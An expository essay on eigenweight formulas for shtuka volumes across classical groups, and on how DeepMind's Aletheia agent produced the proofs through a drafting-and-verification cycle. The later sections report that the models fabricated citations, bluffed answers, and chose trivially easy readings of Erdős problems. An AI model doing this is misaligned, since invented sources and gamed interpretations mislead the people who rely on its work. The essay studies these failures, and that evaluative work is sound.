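For k = 3, the permutation has a cycle of length 2, so the first strip has two boxes. It can be removed from (5, 2) in two ways. Taking it from the first row leaves (3, 2), with dimension 5, and taking the whole second row leaves (5), with dimension 1. The character is therefore 5 + 1 = 6. From (4, 3), the strip can only be the last two boxes of the second row, which leaves (4, 1), with dimension 4. The eigenweight is 6 − 4 = 2.

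For k = 4, the first strip has three boxes. The only such strip in (6, 2) lies in the first row, and removing it leaves (3, 2), which has dimension 5. The only one in (5, 3) is the second row, and removing it leaves (5), which has dimension 1. The eigenweight is 5 − 1 = 4.

| k | Cycle lengths | Character with plus sign | Character with minus sign | Eigenweight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | (4, 2): 9 | (3, 3): 5 | 4 |
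| 3 | 2, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | (5, 2): 6 | (4, 3): 4 | 2 |
| 4 | 3, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | (6, 2): 5 | (5, 3): 1 | 4 |

The case k = 4 also shows a diagram dropping out because it isn't a hook. The integrand contains s(4, 4) with coefficient −4, and integration turns s(4, 4) into s(2, 2). In power sums, s(2, 2) is p₁⁴/12 + p₂²/4 − p₁p₃/3, where every term is a product.

These values agree with the formula that Feng, Yun and Zhang had proved for coweights with two ones. For n = 4, their formula is

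εₖ = 5 − C(5, 4 − k) + 2C(5, 3 − k) − C(5, 2 − k),

where a binomial coefficient with a negative second entry counts as zero. It gives 5 − 10 + 10 − 1 = 4, then 5 − 5 + 2 = 2, then 5 − 1 = 4. Their proof, which is the one they took from Gemini Deep Think, doesn't use characters. It writes the sum over pairs of axes as one sum inside another and simplifies the two sums with interpolation formulas, so the agreement is a real check on the new method.

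### The general formula

The same steps work for any m. Feng states the result as follows, for k from 1 to n:

εₖ = (−1)^(m(n−m)) · cₖ · ∑ⱼ (−1)^j · χ(πⱼ + Π; k − 1, 1^N), with j running from 0 to min(k, m) − 1.

In this formula:

- πⱼ is the hook with k boxes, j of them below the first row. The upper limit on j keeps it to at most m rows.
- Π is the rectangle with m rows and n − m columns, and πⱼ + Π is the diagram obtained by adding n − m boxes to each of the m rows.
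- The cycle type (k − 1, 1^N) has one cycle of length k − 1 and N cycles of length 1, where N = m(n − m) + 1. For k = 1 there are only the N cycles of length 1.
- cₖ is m when k = 1 and is 1 otherwise.

The factor cₖ appears because the integrand for k = 1 contains p₀(A), which is the sum of m ones. For GL₄ and (1, 1, 0, 0), this gives ε₁ = 2 · 5 = 10, where 5 is the dimension for (3, 2). The binomial formula also gives 10.

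When m = 1, the only diagram is a single row of n + k − 1 boxes. There is only one way to take it apart, so the character is 1 and the formula gives (−1)^(n−1), as before. When m = 2, Feng recovers the full binomial formula for every n, after what the paper calls "some tedious simplification".

For m = 3, the smallest new case is GL₆. The smaller groups follow from known cases, because for k ≥ 2 the eigenweights don't change when m becomes n − m. Replacing the variables in A by the other n − m variables changes the integrand only by a sign and by terms that turn into products, since p₁ of the other variables is p₁ − p₁(A), and the same holds for pₖ₋₁. Reversing the differences in the denominators cancels the sign. So GL₅ with three ones has the same eigenweights as GL₅ with two ones, apart from ε₁.

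For GL₆ with three ones, the formula gives the eigenweights −198, −54, −98, −110 and −170 for k = 2, …, 6. The last comes from three hooks. Adding the three-by-three square to (6) gives (9, 3, 3), and removing a strip of five boxes leaves (4, 3, 3), which has dimension 210. In the same way, the hooks (5, 1) and (4, 1, 1) lead to (8, 2) and (7, 3), with dimensions 35 and 75, but each of their strips crosses two rows and so contributes a minus sign. With the formula's other signs, the eigenweight is −(210 + 35 − 75) = −170.

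These numbers show no simple pattern. Feng warns that the general values are much more complex than the earlier examples, and Wang and Wei remark that even for general linear groups the formulas involve complicated information such as the character tables of symmetric groups. The formula doesn't show why an eigenweight has the value it does, but it is better for calculation than the remark suggests, because it never requires a whole character table.

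There are at most m hooks. A diagram with m rows has at most m border strips of any given length, and after one is removed, only a dimension remains to be computed. Each eigenweight is therefore a signed sum of at most m² dimensions, apart from the factor m when k = 1. For GL₂₀ and ten ones, this takes at most 100 applications of the hook length formula, instead of the recipe's 184,756 fractions. If m stays fixed while n grows, the number of terms stays bounded, which is a reasonable meaning of "closed form" for a problem like this.

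### What unequal eigenweights do to the volume

The values 4, 2 and 4 also apply to PGL₄, whose zeta factors are ζ(s₁ + 2), ζ(s₂ + 3) and ζ(s₃ + 4). (The value 10 belongs to the extra factor ζ(s + 1) of GL₄, which PGL₄ lacks.) In the volume formula, each leg contributes the first-order operator

D = −(1/log q) · (4 ∂/∂s₁ + 2 ∂/∂s₂ + 4 ∂/∂s₃).

Applying it once to the product of zeta factors and setting the variables to zero gives −1/log q times

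4 ζ′(2)ζ(3)ζ(4) + 2 ζ(2)ζ′(3)ζ(4) + 4 ζ(2)ζ(3)ζ′(4).

The derivative at 3 has half the weight of the derivatives at 2 and 4. For the coweight (1, 0, 0, 0), all three have equal weight. Rescaling η multiplies all three eigenweights by the same factor, so it cannot make unequal ones equal.

A shtuka for PGL₄ can't have just one leg of this type, because the leg changes the bundle's degree by 2 and the degree must stay the same modulo 4. Two legs are possible, and the volume formula of Feng, Yun and Zhang then applies D twice. The second derivatives at 2, 3 and 4 have coefficients 16, 4 and 16. The coefficients of the mixed derivatives are 16 for the pair 2 and 3, 32 for 2 and 4, and 16 for 3 and 4. On the projective line with q = 2, the volume is about 0.058.

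### Why the route through combinatorics was unexpected

In the Aletheia report, Feng and colleagues say that the agent used techniques from algebraic combinatorics, a field unfamiliar to the three mathematicians who had posed the question. Algebraic combinatorics studies algebraic objects through discrete ones such as partitions and diagrams. The three had found their own formulas using interpolation and identities between symmetric polynomials, and they wrote that the remaining cases "proved more challenging".

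The question gave them little reason to think of characters. The symmetric group in the question permutes the n variables, but the characters in the answer belong to larger symmetric groups, which enter only when one expands the integrand in Schur polynomials. These groups permute N + k − 1 objects, which is the degree of the integrand and has no direct connection with the number of variables. For GL₄, they permute 6, 7 and 8 objects as k goes from 2 to 4. For GL₂₀ and ten ones, they permute between 102 and 120.

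A specialist in combinatorics would probably have found that expansion a natural thing to try. In *Equivariant Schubert calculus and geometric Satake*, Labelle (2023) calls it a classical result that Schur polynomials multiply by the same rules as Schubert cycles, the basic building blocks in the cohomology of a Grassmannian. Duncan's notes for a university course cover the correspondence between Schur functions and the representations of both symmetric and general linear groups. The links between Grassmannians, Schur polynomials and characters were thus well known, even if the people who posed the question had not thought of using them here.

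Aletheia's proof and the one by Feng, Yun and Zhang both start from a localization formula that the three had proved themselves. The approaches diverge at the next step, when Aletheia expands the integrand in Schur polynomials.

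## The other classical groups, and the cases the paper leaves out

For GLₙ, the symmetries of the problem only permute the variables x₁, …, xₙ. Orthogonal and symplectic groups also allow changes of sign, because the diagonal entries of their matrices come in inverse pairs. Each xᵢ therefore has a partner −xᵢ, and the group can swap the two. Mathematicians label the general linear groups type A, the odd orthogonal groups type B, the symplectic groups type C and the even orthogonal groups type D.

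A polynomial that stays the same whenever a variable changes sign contains only even powers of each variable, so from here on pₖ means the power sum of the squares, x₁^(2k) + ⋯ + xₙ^(2k). The four-step recipe does not change.

### Odd orthogonal groups

SO₂ₙ₊₁, the group of rotations in 2n + 1 dimensions, has only one nonzero minuscule coweight, (1, 0, …, 0). The corresponding flag variety is a quadric, the space of solutions to a single quadratic equation, and has dimension 2n − 1. Of the 2n + 1 coordinate axes, 2n lie on the quadric. These are the fixed points for localization and come in pairs, one for xᵢ and one for −xᵢ.

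Differentiating pₖ with respect to x₁ gives 2k · x₁^(2k−1), and η is x₁^(2n). The denominator at the first fixed point is −x₁ times the product of all x₁² − xⱼ² with j ≥ 2. Its term in the sum is therefore

−2k · x₁^(2n+2k−2) / ∏ⱼ≥₂ (x₁² − xⱼ²).

Only even powers remain, so the points for x₁ and −x₁ contribute the same amount. Adding up all n pairs gives −4k times the sum that appeared for projective space, with squares in place of the variables. That sum is hₖ, and k · hₖ is pₖ plus products of lower-degree terms, so the eigenweight is −4 for every k.

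The SO₃ case can be checked against PGL₂, which is the same group and had eigenweight −1. The two eigenweights differ because the standard η for SO₃ is four times the one for PGL₂.

Aletheia had no part in this formula. The interaction card, DeepMind's short record of the prompts, lists questions about types A, C and D only, and Feng quotes the type B result from the earlier paper. Feng, Yun and Zhang proved it there by reducing it to their calculation for GLₙ, and they credit no AI for the proof. One line of their proof has the differences in the denominator reversed, which would make the sign depend on n, but the final −4 is right.

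Since the eigenweights are all equal, the volume for r legs is (4/log q)^r times the r-th derivative of ζ(s + 2)ζ(s + 4) ⋯ ζ(s + 2n) at s = 0, apart from the usual constants.

### Even orthogonal groups and the Pfaffian

In even dimensions the relevant group is PSO₂ₙ, in which a rotation and its negative count as equal. Its symmetries can change the signs of only an even number of the xᵢ at once. These changes leave the product x₁x₂ ⋯ xₙ the same, so it is an extra invariant, called the Pfaffian (Pf). The square of a skew-symmetric matrix's Pfaffian is its determinant, which here is x₁²x₂² ⋯ xₙ². Newton's identities express pₙ as a multiple of Pf² plus other products of generators, so pₙ is redundant. The generators are therefore p₁, …, pₙ₋₁ and Pf.

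For the standard coweight (1, 0, …, 0), the flag variety is again a quadric with 2n fixed points, but its dimension is now 2n − 2. The denominators no longer contain the factor −x₁, and η is x₁^(2n−1). The calculation for pₖ is otherwise the same and gives 4.

The Pfaffian contains x₁ only to the first power, so its derivative is x₂ ⋯ xₙ, and multiplying by η gives x₁^(2n−2) · Pf. Since Pf takes the same value at every fixed point, we can take it out of the integral. The remaining integral, of x₁^(2n−2) over the quadric, is 2, the number of points where a typical line meets a quadric. So the eigenweight of the Pfaffian is 2.

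Feng, Yun and Zhang, who also worked out this case, point out a consistency check. The operator obeys the product rule, so it must multiply Pf² by twice the eigenweight of Pf. Pf² is also an elementary symmetric polynomial in the squares, and they had shown that the operator multiplies all such polynomials by 4, so the eigenweight of Pf must be 2.

The geometry also shows why the Pfaffian is different. On an odd-dimensional quadric, powers of a single class span the cohomology. An even-dimensional quadric has one extra class in its middle dimension, and the derivative of the Pfaffian is that class. Wang and Wei prove a criterion for all the eigenweights to be equal. For minuscule coweights, it amounts to requiring that powers of one class span the cohomology. SO₂ₙ₊₁ meets this criterion, as does PGLₙ when the coweight has a single 1.

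This also explains the values 4, 2 and 4 found earlier for PGL₄ and the coweight (1, 1, 0, 0). PGL₄ is the same group as PSO₆, and the Grassmannian of planes in four-dimensional space is a quadric of dimension 4. The six pairs of axes in that space correspond to x₁, x₂, x₃ and their negatives. The value 2 belongs to the cubic invariant, which is the Pfaffian.

### The spin coweight of the symplectic groups

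The spin coweight is (½, …, ½). Its half-integer entries are allowed only in groups such as PSp₂ₙ, where a symplectic matrix and its negative count as equal. This coweight is one of the cases that Feng, Yun and Zhang left open.

The flag variety now consists of the n-dimensional subspaces on which the symplectic form vanishes. It has dimension n(n + 1)/2 and 2ⁿ fixed points, one for each choice of signs. The derivative of pₖ is k(x₁^(2k−1) + ⋯ + xₙ^(2k−1)), and η is the N-th power of ½(x₁ + ⋯ + xₙ), where N is the dimension plus 1. The integrand is again a product of power sums, so Frobenius's identity expands it in Schur polynomials.

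The new step is the integration. For GLₙ, it cut a rectangle off each diagram. Here, summing over all choices of sign cancels every monomial with an odd exponent. The result for each diagram depends on the rows that remain after subtracting the staircase ρ = (n, n − 1, …, 1). If they all have even length, halving them gives a partition π, and the integral is, up to sign, the Schur polynomial of π in the squares of the variables. Otherwise, the integral is zero. For n = 3, the diagram (5, 2, 1) leaves (2), which becomes (1), while (4, 3, 1) leaves two rows of length 1, so its integral is zero.

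The rest of the proof is the same as for GLₙ. Feng states the result for n ≥ 2 and k from 1 to n:

εₖ = (−1)^(N−1) · 2^(−N) · ∑ⱼ (−1)^j · χ(2πⱼ + ρ; 2k − 1, 1^N), with j running from 0 to k − 1.

As before, πⱼ is the hook with k boxes, j of them below the first row. The diagram 2πⱼ has rows twice as long, and adding ρ means adding the staircase row by row.

For PSp₆, N is 7 and ρ is (3, 2, 1). When k = 2, the two diagrams are (7, 2, 1) and (5, 4, 1), and the first strip to remove has three boxes. For (7, 2, 1), removing the strip from the first row leaves dimension 35, and removing the whole second and third rows leaves dimension 1 with a minus sign, so the character is 34. For (5, 4, 1), removing a strip across the first two rows gives −21 and removing one from the second row gives 15, so the character is −6. The eigenweight is (34 + 6)/128 = 5/16. The other two eigenweights are both 1/2,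 so a leg differentiates ζ(s + 2), ζ(s + 4) and ζ(s + 6) with strengths in the ratio 8 : 5 : 8.

The formula also passes a test in the smallest case. PSp₄ is the same group as SO₅, and its spin coweight is the standard coweight of SO₅, so its two eigenweights should be equal. The characters give −1/4 for both. This is the expected value, −4 divided by 16, because η is 16 times smaller in the symplectic coordinates.

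### The spin coweights of the even orthogonal groups

PSO₂ₙ has two spin coweights, (½, …, ½) and the same with a minus sign on the last entry. A symmetry of the group swaps them, so they have the same eigenweights. N is now n(n − 1)/2 + 1, and the staircase is the smaller δ = (n − 1, …, 1, 0). For odd n, Feng proves that

εₖ = (−1)^(N−1) · 2^(n−1−N) · ∑ⱼ (−1)^j · χ(2πⱼ + δ; 2k − 1, 1^N), with j running from 0 to k − 1,

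for k from 1 to n − 1, and that

ε(Pf) = (−1)^(N−1) · 2^(n−2−N) · N · f(δ).

Here f(δ) is the dimension of the symmetric-group representation for the staircase. It equals (N − 1)! divided by the product of (2i − 1)^(n−i) for i from 1 to n − 1.

The Pfaffian needs a separate argument because its derivative is half of the Schur polynomial for a column of n − 1 boxes, not a power sum. Each multiplication by x₁ + ⋯ + xₙ adds one box in every allowed position, and after N of them, only the staircase ρ contributes to the Pfaffian. The proof counts the ways to grow the column into ρ. One new box goes at the bottom of the column, at any of the N steps, and the others form a copy of δ, so there are N · f(δ) ways.

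The sums for types C and D are the same, because the staircase δ for n + 1 equals ρ for n and N is the same. The formula for PSO₂ₙ₊₂ therefore gives 2ⁿ times the values for PSp₂ₙ. Feng lists 44/16, 19/16, 28/16 and 41/16 for PSp₈, so the power sums of PSO₁₀ have eigenweights 44, 19, 28 and 41. The product formula gives 33 for the Pfaffian. Wang and Wei's separate formula for the first eigenweight of any group also gives 44.

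### Why even n is different

The operator preserves degree. The Pfaffian has degree n and pₖ has degree 2k, so for odd n no other generator shares the Pfaffian's degree, and the operator can only multiply it by a number. If n = 2m, however, pₘ and Pf have the same degree, and the operator can mix them. The formula for εₖ still holds for every other k. For these two generators, the operator acts, up to products, by

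pₘ → a · pₘ + c · Pf and Pf → b · pₘ + d · Pf.

The formulas for εₘ and ε(Pf) give a and d. Writing K for (−1)^(N−1) · 2^(n−1−N), the other two entries are

c = K · m · χ(ρ; 2m − 1, 1^N) and b = (K/n) · ∑ⱼ (−1)^j · fⱼ, with j running from 0 to m − 1,

where fⱼ is the number of ways to build the diagram 2πⱼ + δ from a column of n − 1 boxes, adding one box at a time. The two missing eigenweights are the eigenvalues of this two-by-two matrix.

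Feng works this out for PSO₈. The entry c uses the character of the staircase (4, 3, 2, 1), computed earlier as −48, so c = −6. The other entries are a = 5/2, b = −1/8 and d = 7/2, and the eigenvalues are 4 and 2. With the values for p₁ and p₃, the full list is 4, 4, 4 and 2, the same as for the standard coweight. The two lists must match because PSO₈ has an exceptional threefold symmetry, called triality, that permutes the standard coweight and the two spin coweights.

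Although the lists agree, the operators don't commute. Ignoring products, applying the spin operator to p₂ and then the standard one gives 10p₂ − 12Pf, while the reverse order gives 10p₂ − 24Pf. This settles a question that Feng, Yun and Zhang had left open. Their volume formula assumes that the operators for all the legs commute, so it doesn't cover shtukas that combine standard and spin legs, though it still holds for PSO₈ when every leg has the same type.

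PSO₈ is the smallest simple group where the operators fail to commute, but PSO₄, which is not simple, gives an easier example. It is two copies of PGL₂, with one quadratic invariant each, u and v. A spin operator acts on one copy only, sending u to 0 and v to −v. The standard operator involves both copies and sends u to 3u + v. Applying the standard operator to u and then the spin operator gives −v, while the opposite order gives 0. So the failure to commute does not require triality, and a short hand calculation could have found it.

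### Closed numbers, character sums and omissions

The results for the classical groups differ a good deal in how explicit they are.

| Group and coweight | Eigenweights | Where the formula came from |
|---|---|---|
| GLₙ, one 1 | (−1)^(n−1) for all k | Feng, Yun and Zhang |
| GLₙ, two ones | Binomial formula | Feng, Yun and Zhang |
| GLₙ, three or more ones | Sum of at most m characters | Aletheia |
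| SO₂ₙ₊₁, standard | −4 for all k | Feng, Yun and Zhang |
| PSp₂ₙ, spin | Sum of k characters | Aletheia |
| PSO₂ₙ, standard | 4, and 2 for the Pfaffian | Feng, Yun and Zhang |
| PSO₂ₙ, spin, n odd | Sum of k characters, and a product for the Pfaffian | Aletheia |
| PSO₂ₙ, spin, n even | The same sums, except for a two-by-two matrix in degree n | Aletheia |

In the spin cases, the first eigenweight also has a closed form, because for k = 1 the only character is a dimension, which the hook length formula gives as a product. Each of the others is a signed sum of at most n² dimensions, by the same count as for GLₙ. For PSp₂₀ that is at most 100 terms, compared with 1,024 fractions in the localization sum. But the number of terms grows with n, whereas for GLₙ it stays bounded if m is fixed, so "closed form" is a looser description here.

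Wang and Wei avoid characters and describe their formulas as more elementary. For the power sums in the spin cases, they use factorials, binomial and multinomial coefficients, and a square root. But the formulas as written include sums over all permutations, of n objects for PSp₂ₙ and of n − 1 objects for PSO₂ₙ. They are easier to state without representation theory, but Feng's version is often shorter for hand calculation.

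The theorems cover only minuscule coweights, and few coweights are minuscule. SO₂ₙ₊₁, for example, has infinitely many coweights but only one nonzero minuscule one. For most of the others, the space of possible alterations has singular points, so the localization formula doesn't apply in this form. Wang and Wei later extended the results to all coweights.

The paper also leaves out the five exceptional groups, which belong to none of the infinite families. Only two of them, E₆ and E₇, have nonzero minuscule coweights. Feng omits them because the aim was a formula for a whole family, and the four-step recipe is enough for a single group. The localization sums have 27 terms for E₆ and 56 for E₇, which a computer could easily handle, but Feng, Yun and Zhang write that they had not done the calculation.

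## How Aletheia found the proof

Aletheia produced its formulas for types A, C and D from three prompts, one per type. For each prompt, the agent ran a cycle of drafting, checking and repair. Google DeepMind built this cycle for research mathematics in general, with nothing specific to shtukas or symmetric groups.

### From prompt to answer

Feng and colleagues call the three parts of the cycle the Generator, the Verifier and the Reviser. Each part is a set of calls to a Gemini base model, the language model that the agent runs on. The base model used for the eigenweights result dates from November 2025.

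The Generator writes a candidate solution. For the first prompt, this is a formula for the eigenweights of GLₙ and a proof of it. The Verifier checks the solution for errors without seeing the working that led to it. If the flaws are small, the Reviser writes a new version, which the Verifier also checks. If a flaw is fatal, the Generator starts again. The cycle continues until the Verifier approves a version or Aletheia reaches a limit on attempts that the developers set beforehand. If it reaches the limit first, Aletheia returns no solution.

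A draft answer to the eigenweights question could have either kind of flaw. A draft for GLₙ that left out the factor of m at k = 1 would get the first eigenweight wrong, but a one-line correction would fix it. A type D draft that treated the Pfaffian as an eigenvector for every n would have a more serious flaw, because the case of even n needs a further calculation. DeepMind's interaction card doesn't show whether Aletheia made either mistake, because it lists only the final answer to each prompt and doesn't give the number of earlier drafts.

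Others outside DeepMind had also used this kind of design. Yichen Huang and Lin Yang had shown that a hand-built cycle of solving and checking could bring GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro or Grok 4 to gold-medal standard on the 2025 olympiad problems. George Salafatinos had built a similar system called FullProof, which DeepMind's team learned of only after collecting their own results.

### Why the Verifier doesn't see the working

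DeepMind's team first tried giving Deep Think more computing time. Deep Think explores several ideas in parallel, so the team could vary how much computation it used. They ran it without tools on 30 problems in the style of the International Mathematical Olympiad, once per problem at each level of computation, and human experts graded the proofs. Scores rose substantially as computation grew by orders of magnitude, then levelled off.

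More computation also helped on FutureMath Basic, DeepMind's internal set of PhD-level exercises, but accuracy was much lower. Mathematicians who assessed the model found that its mistakes and fabrications made it ineffective on the longer arguments that research requires. The team concluded that more computing time alone would not be enough.

They had also noticed that the model could find flaws it had missed while writing if they separated the finished answer from the working and added suitable instructions. Feng and colleagues offer two possible explanations. One is that training encourages the model to guess or bluff when it has to produce an answer. The other is that a model estimates how likely a statement is from all the text in its context, so a long stretch of reasoning towards a false conclusion can seem to support it.

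Showing the Verifier the model's working would help test these explanations. The Verifier should miss more errors if the working itself misleads the model, but seeing it should do little harm if the only problem is the pressure to produce an answer. Feng and colleagues report no such experiment and say only that separate checking works in practice, whatever the mechanism.

### Search, citations and Python

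Research proofs rely on published theorems, and a language model without access to the literature tends to cite ones that don't exist. In one example from the Aletheia report, a model without search had to settle a question about a particular knot. It based its proof on "Theorem 3.1" of a nonexistent paper, for which it named two authors and gave a journal, volume and page numbers.

Internet access alone didn't solve this. The team had to train the model extensively to use Google Search and a web browser, after which it invented far fewer titles and authors. The remaining errors were harder to spot, because a reader had to read the cited paper to find them, rather than just check that it existed. For example, when asked about the divisors of whole numbers, the trained model cited a real 1976 paper by János Galambos for a "classical result" that the paper doesn't contain.

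This weakness was unlikely to affect the eigenweights proof, because the proof's combinatorial ingredients, such as Frobenius's identity and the Murnaghan–Nakayama rule, are in standard textbooks, which Feng cites. A specialist can confirm from memory that the proof states them correctly. A proof that relied on a technical proposition from an obscure paper would have been much riskier.

Letting the model run calculations in Python made only a marginal difference to computational errors. Feng and colleagues suggest that Gemini was already good at such calculations and that further progress may need more specialised tools.

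### What the Verifier's approval is worth

Two earlier DeepMind systems, AlphaGeometry and AlphaProof, write machine-checkable proofs. Aletheia's Verifier instead relies on a Gemini base model, as the Generator does, so it may well miss the Generator's mistakes. Its approval is evidence that a proof is correct but doesn't guarantee it. DeepMind has published some figures on how often the Verifier is right.

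Aletheia's best results are on olympiad-style problems. In the March version of the report, it scored 93% overall without tools, and 96% on the 29 of 30 problems for which it returned a solution. The February version by Feng and colleagues gave these scores as 95.1% and 98.3%. The version of Deep Think that reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025 had scored 65.7%.

The FutureMath exercises are closer to research, and their figures are the same in both versions. Aletheia approved and returned solutions to fewer than 60% of the exercises, and more than 82% of those solutions were correct. If the true figures are near these limits, it solved about 49% of the exercises, got about 11% wrong and left about 40% unanswered.

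These results probably overstate the ability of the version of Aletheia that found the eigenweights, because they come from a January 2026 base model that the team describes as substantially stronger than the November one. The best evidence of the November model's ability is the December 2025 trial on 700 Erdős problems. Aletheia returned 212 answers as potentially correct. Mathematicians could give a definite verdict on 200 of them, and judged 137 fundamentally flawed and 63 technically correct.

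The share of correct answers fell from over 82% on the exercises to 31.5% on the Erdős problems. Another comparison suggests that much of this drop came from the difficulty of the questions rather than the older base model. When Aletheia failed to solve an exercise, the published limits imply that it returned a wrong answer, instead of none, at most 21% of the time. On the Erdős problems, leaving out the 12 ambiguous answers, it did so in 137 of 625 failures, or 22%. The filter let through a similar share of failures in both trials, but there were far more failures on the Erdős problems.

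Approval is strong evidence for a proof when Aletheia had a good chance of solving the question, but if specialists had failed to solve it for decades, an approved proof is still more likely wrong than right. The eigenweights question probably fell somewhere in between, so it helped that the general formula could be compared with the known cases of one and two ones.

Of the 63 technically correct answers in the Erdős trial, 50 were correct only because Aletheia had read the question in a way that Erdős clearly hadn't intended, often one that made the problem trivial. Feng and colleagues describe this weakness as a general tendency to choose the reading that is easiest to answer.

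An eigenweight, by contrast, has an exact algebraic definition that is hard to misread. Only the term "closed form" is open to interpretation. Aletheia's answer went well beyond the easiest reading, which would have allowed it to return the localization sum as a formula.

Checking a proof with a language model or a formal proof checker doesn't establish that the result is new or that the proof credits the right people. Feng and colleagues note that formal verification can't guarantee accurate attribution, and they warn of "subconscious plagiarism", in which a model reproduces something from its training data without identifying the source.

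### The same prompts without the cycle

To find out how much Aletheia's design contributed, DeepMind's team gave the prompts used for their research papers to Deep Think. Deep Think used the same base model as Aletheia and the amount of computation used to reach the gold-medal standard. Across all the prompts, the two systems used similar total amounts of computation.

| Work | Result for Deep Think |
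|---|---|
| Arithmetic volumes (Feng, Yun and Zhang) | Correct |
| Eigenweights | Failed on all three prompts |
| Independent sets | Solved the first prompt, failed on the second and more important one |
| Generalization of Erdős problem 1051 | Essentially succeeded, though the team couldn't replicate the exchange exactly |
| Bounds for Markov decision processes, a model of step-by-step decisions | Satisfactory, but a weaker bound than Aletheia's |

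The eigenweights problem is the only one in the table on which Deep Think made no progress. Deep Think and Aletheia used the same base model, so a more capable or better-informed language model can't explain the difference. The most natural explanation is that Deep Think made errors that Aletheia's Verifier would have caught.

That explanation is plausible, but the comparison is too small to establish it. The three failures are closer to one observation than to three, because the proofs for types C and D adapt the method for type A. A system that misses the idea of expanding the integrand in Schur polynomials will probably fail all three prompts. Feng and colleagues give one outcome for each prompt and don't describe what went wrong, so it isn't clear whether Deep Think found a false formula, left a gap in a proof or missed the idea.

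Results can also vary a good deal between runs. The team ran Aletheia twice on the First Proof problems, with a different base model each time. Both runs returned answers to the same six problems, but the experts' verdicts differed on three of them. The second run misinterpreted one of these three, which the first had not misread, but only the second run succeeded on the other two. Aletheia made a single attempt at each eigenweights prompt, so luck could have affected the results either way.

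The choice of prompts also favours Aletheia. The team tested Deep Think on questions Aletheia had already answered, so Aletheia's score was perfect from the start. The same is true of a second comparison, on the 13 Erdős problems Aletheia had answered meaningfully and correctly. Deep Think solved 8 of these, using about twice as much computation per problem. A fairer test would include problems chosen without regard to which system had solved them.

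The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of the cycle of drafting and checking. Aletheia has its own instructions and relies heavily on search, and Feng and colleagues don't specify which tools Deep Think could use in this test. The two systems' computation matches only across the set as a whole, so Deep Think may have used much less than Aletheia on the eigenweights.

Deep Think might have solved the general case with more computation. The team had earlier followed the progress of several models on a special family of eigenweights whose values Feng, Yun and Zhang already knew. At first no model could find them, but the attempts improved as computation increased, until the olympiad version of Deep Think succeeded. The general case is harder, but given that progress, it is risky to conclude that Deep Think could never have solved it.

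The eigenweights paper grew out of a larger effort to test AI on research-level problems, and the systems made no progress on most of them without human help. The comparison with Deep Think covers one of the successes, so it provides little evidence of how often Aletheia's design turns a failure into a solution.

### What the answers look like

Aletheia's solutions resemble short research papers. The Aletheia report includes one in full, for a FutureMath exercise on which Deep Think made almost no progress. The exercise involves many particles, each in one of q states, and a parameter β that gives extra weight to arrangements in which many particles share a state. The task is to find the largest β at which an even spread over the states still dominates. The answer is 2(q − 1)/(q − 2) · log(q − 1), which is about 2.77 for three states.

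The solution is about two pages long, with a title, an abstract, headed sections and three references. It works out the threshold in detail but leaves two steps to the reader. It cites a 2005 paper for the claim that only one kind of uneven arrangement can compete with the even spread. It also gives no proof that a certain equation has a single relevant solution, which "one can verify algebraically". Mathematicians often write this way, and a referee would have to look up the first step and work out the second.

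Feng reworked only the exposition of the eigenweight proofs, and the paper still shows that they came from three separate answers. The proofs for types A, C and D each introduce the variables, the coweight, the derivative and η in the same order, then prove an integration lemma and apply it to the generators. The type C proof is less than three pages long, while the type D proof is about five, mainly because of the Pfaffian and the case of even n.

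An author starting from scratch might have looked for one integration lemma covering all three types. Repeating the argument for each type makes the paper longer but easier to check, since a reader can verify the proof for one type without following the others.

One reference in the finished text is hard to attribute to Aletheia's own search. The integration lemmas in the type C and D proofs use a localization formula from the paper by Feng, Yun and Zhang, which was almost certainly not public when Aletheia found its answers. The interaction card instead lists the classical tool, Atiyah–Bott localization. Either the prompt included the newer formula, or Aletheia used the classical theorem and Feng added the more convenient reference while rewriting.

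## What the humans did

People did most of their work on the eigenweights paper before Aletheia received its first prompt or after it returned its third answer. DeepMind's claim of autonomy covers the period in between, so it matters how much people had settled beforehand.

### Turning geometry into algebra

The largest human contribution was formulating the question. Feng, Yun and Zhang needed about 35 pages of their paper to get from spaces of shtukas to the operator on polynomials whose eigenvalues are the eigenweights.

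By that point the question no longer involves the geometry of shtukas. Someone who doesn't know what a shtuka is can find an eigenweight for GL₄ by computing one polynomial and reading off one coefficient. Feng restates the definition in about a page, and Aletheia's proof for GLₙ doesn't use shtukas. Starting from the spaces themselves would have been much harder, and DeepMind doesn't claim that Aletheia could have done it.

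Humans almost certainly also chose the class η, which suits Aletheia's method very well. Because η is a power of x₁ + ⋯ + xₘ, the polynomial to integrate is a product of power sums, which Frobenius's identity can expand. Probably nobody chose η with characters in mind, but a less convenient η would have made the proof longer.

People also built Aletheia, and Feng lists this among the author's contributions. That work served every problem the system tried, so it seems fair not to count it as a human contribution to this particular result, just as mathematicians don't credit the makers of a computer algebra program with the theorems its users prove.

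### From a benchmark problem to a research question

Feng and colleagues write that the project "began almost incidentally". An internal DeepMind benchmark, a set of problems for testing its models, included the special family of eigenweights that Deep Think eventually found. This was almost certainly the family for GLₙ with two ones.

Mathematicians on the project seem to have included some problems from their own research in such benchmarks. Carlo Pagano, for example, contributed a number-theory question that a group of computer scientists needed answered for their work on Markov decision processes. Pagano had already found an answer good enough for their purpose. Deep Think then found a valid solution, and Aletheia found one with a better bound than any person or other system had found, so the computer scientists and Pagano used Aletheia's solution in their paper.

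Deep Think gave a correct formula for the eigenweights. Feng, Yun and Zhang also read its proof and preferred it to their own. Feng and colleagues say this success encouraged them to give Aletheia the general problem.

The general case was a well-chosen next question because a closely related system had just solved a special case, and any general formula could be tested against the known ones. Feng and colleagues write that successes are rare and that finding them may currently require a good intuition for what the systems can and can't do. Here, that intuition came from people who had watched several models work on a smaller version of the same problem.

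### The three queries

DeepMind's interaction card for the paper has six entries, three for the human and three for Aletheia. The name comes from "model cards", the short documents in which developers describe an AI model. The exchange went as follows:

1. The human asked for the eigenweights of type A. Aletheia returned a "fully correct solution", for which the card names the same four tools as in the finished proof.
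2. The human asked about type C. Aletheia returned another fully correct solution, using the same tools in a different way.
3. The human asked about type D, with the same result.

None of the human entries contains a method, a conjectured formula or a correction. The exchange was much simpler than those on the cards for two other papers, where people contributed more. For the paper on independent sets, Aletheia supplied an outline with the crucial ideas, and the two authors worked out the details and found simpler proofs. For the generalization of Erdős problem 1051, people stated and proved a first generalization, then asked Deep Think for a "meaningful, interesting generalization". Deep Think proposed one, supported only by heuristics. People then weakened one of its hypotheses, proved the result and found examples showing that it was the best possible.

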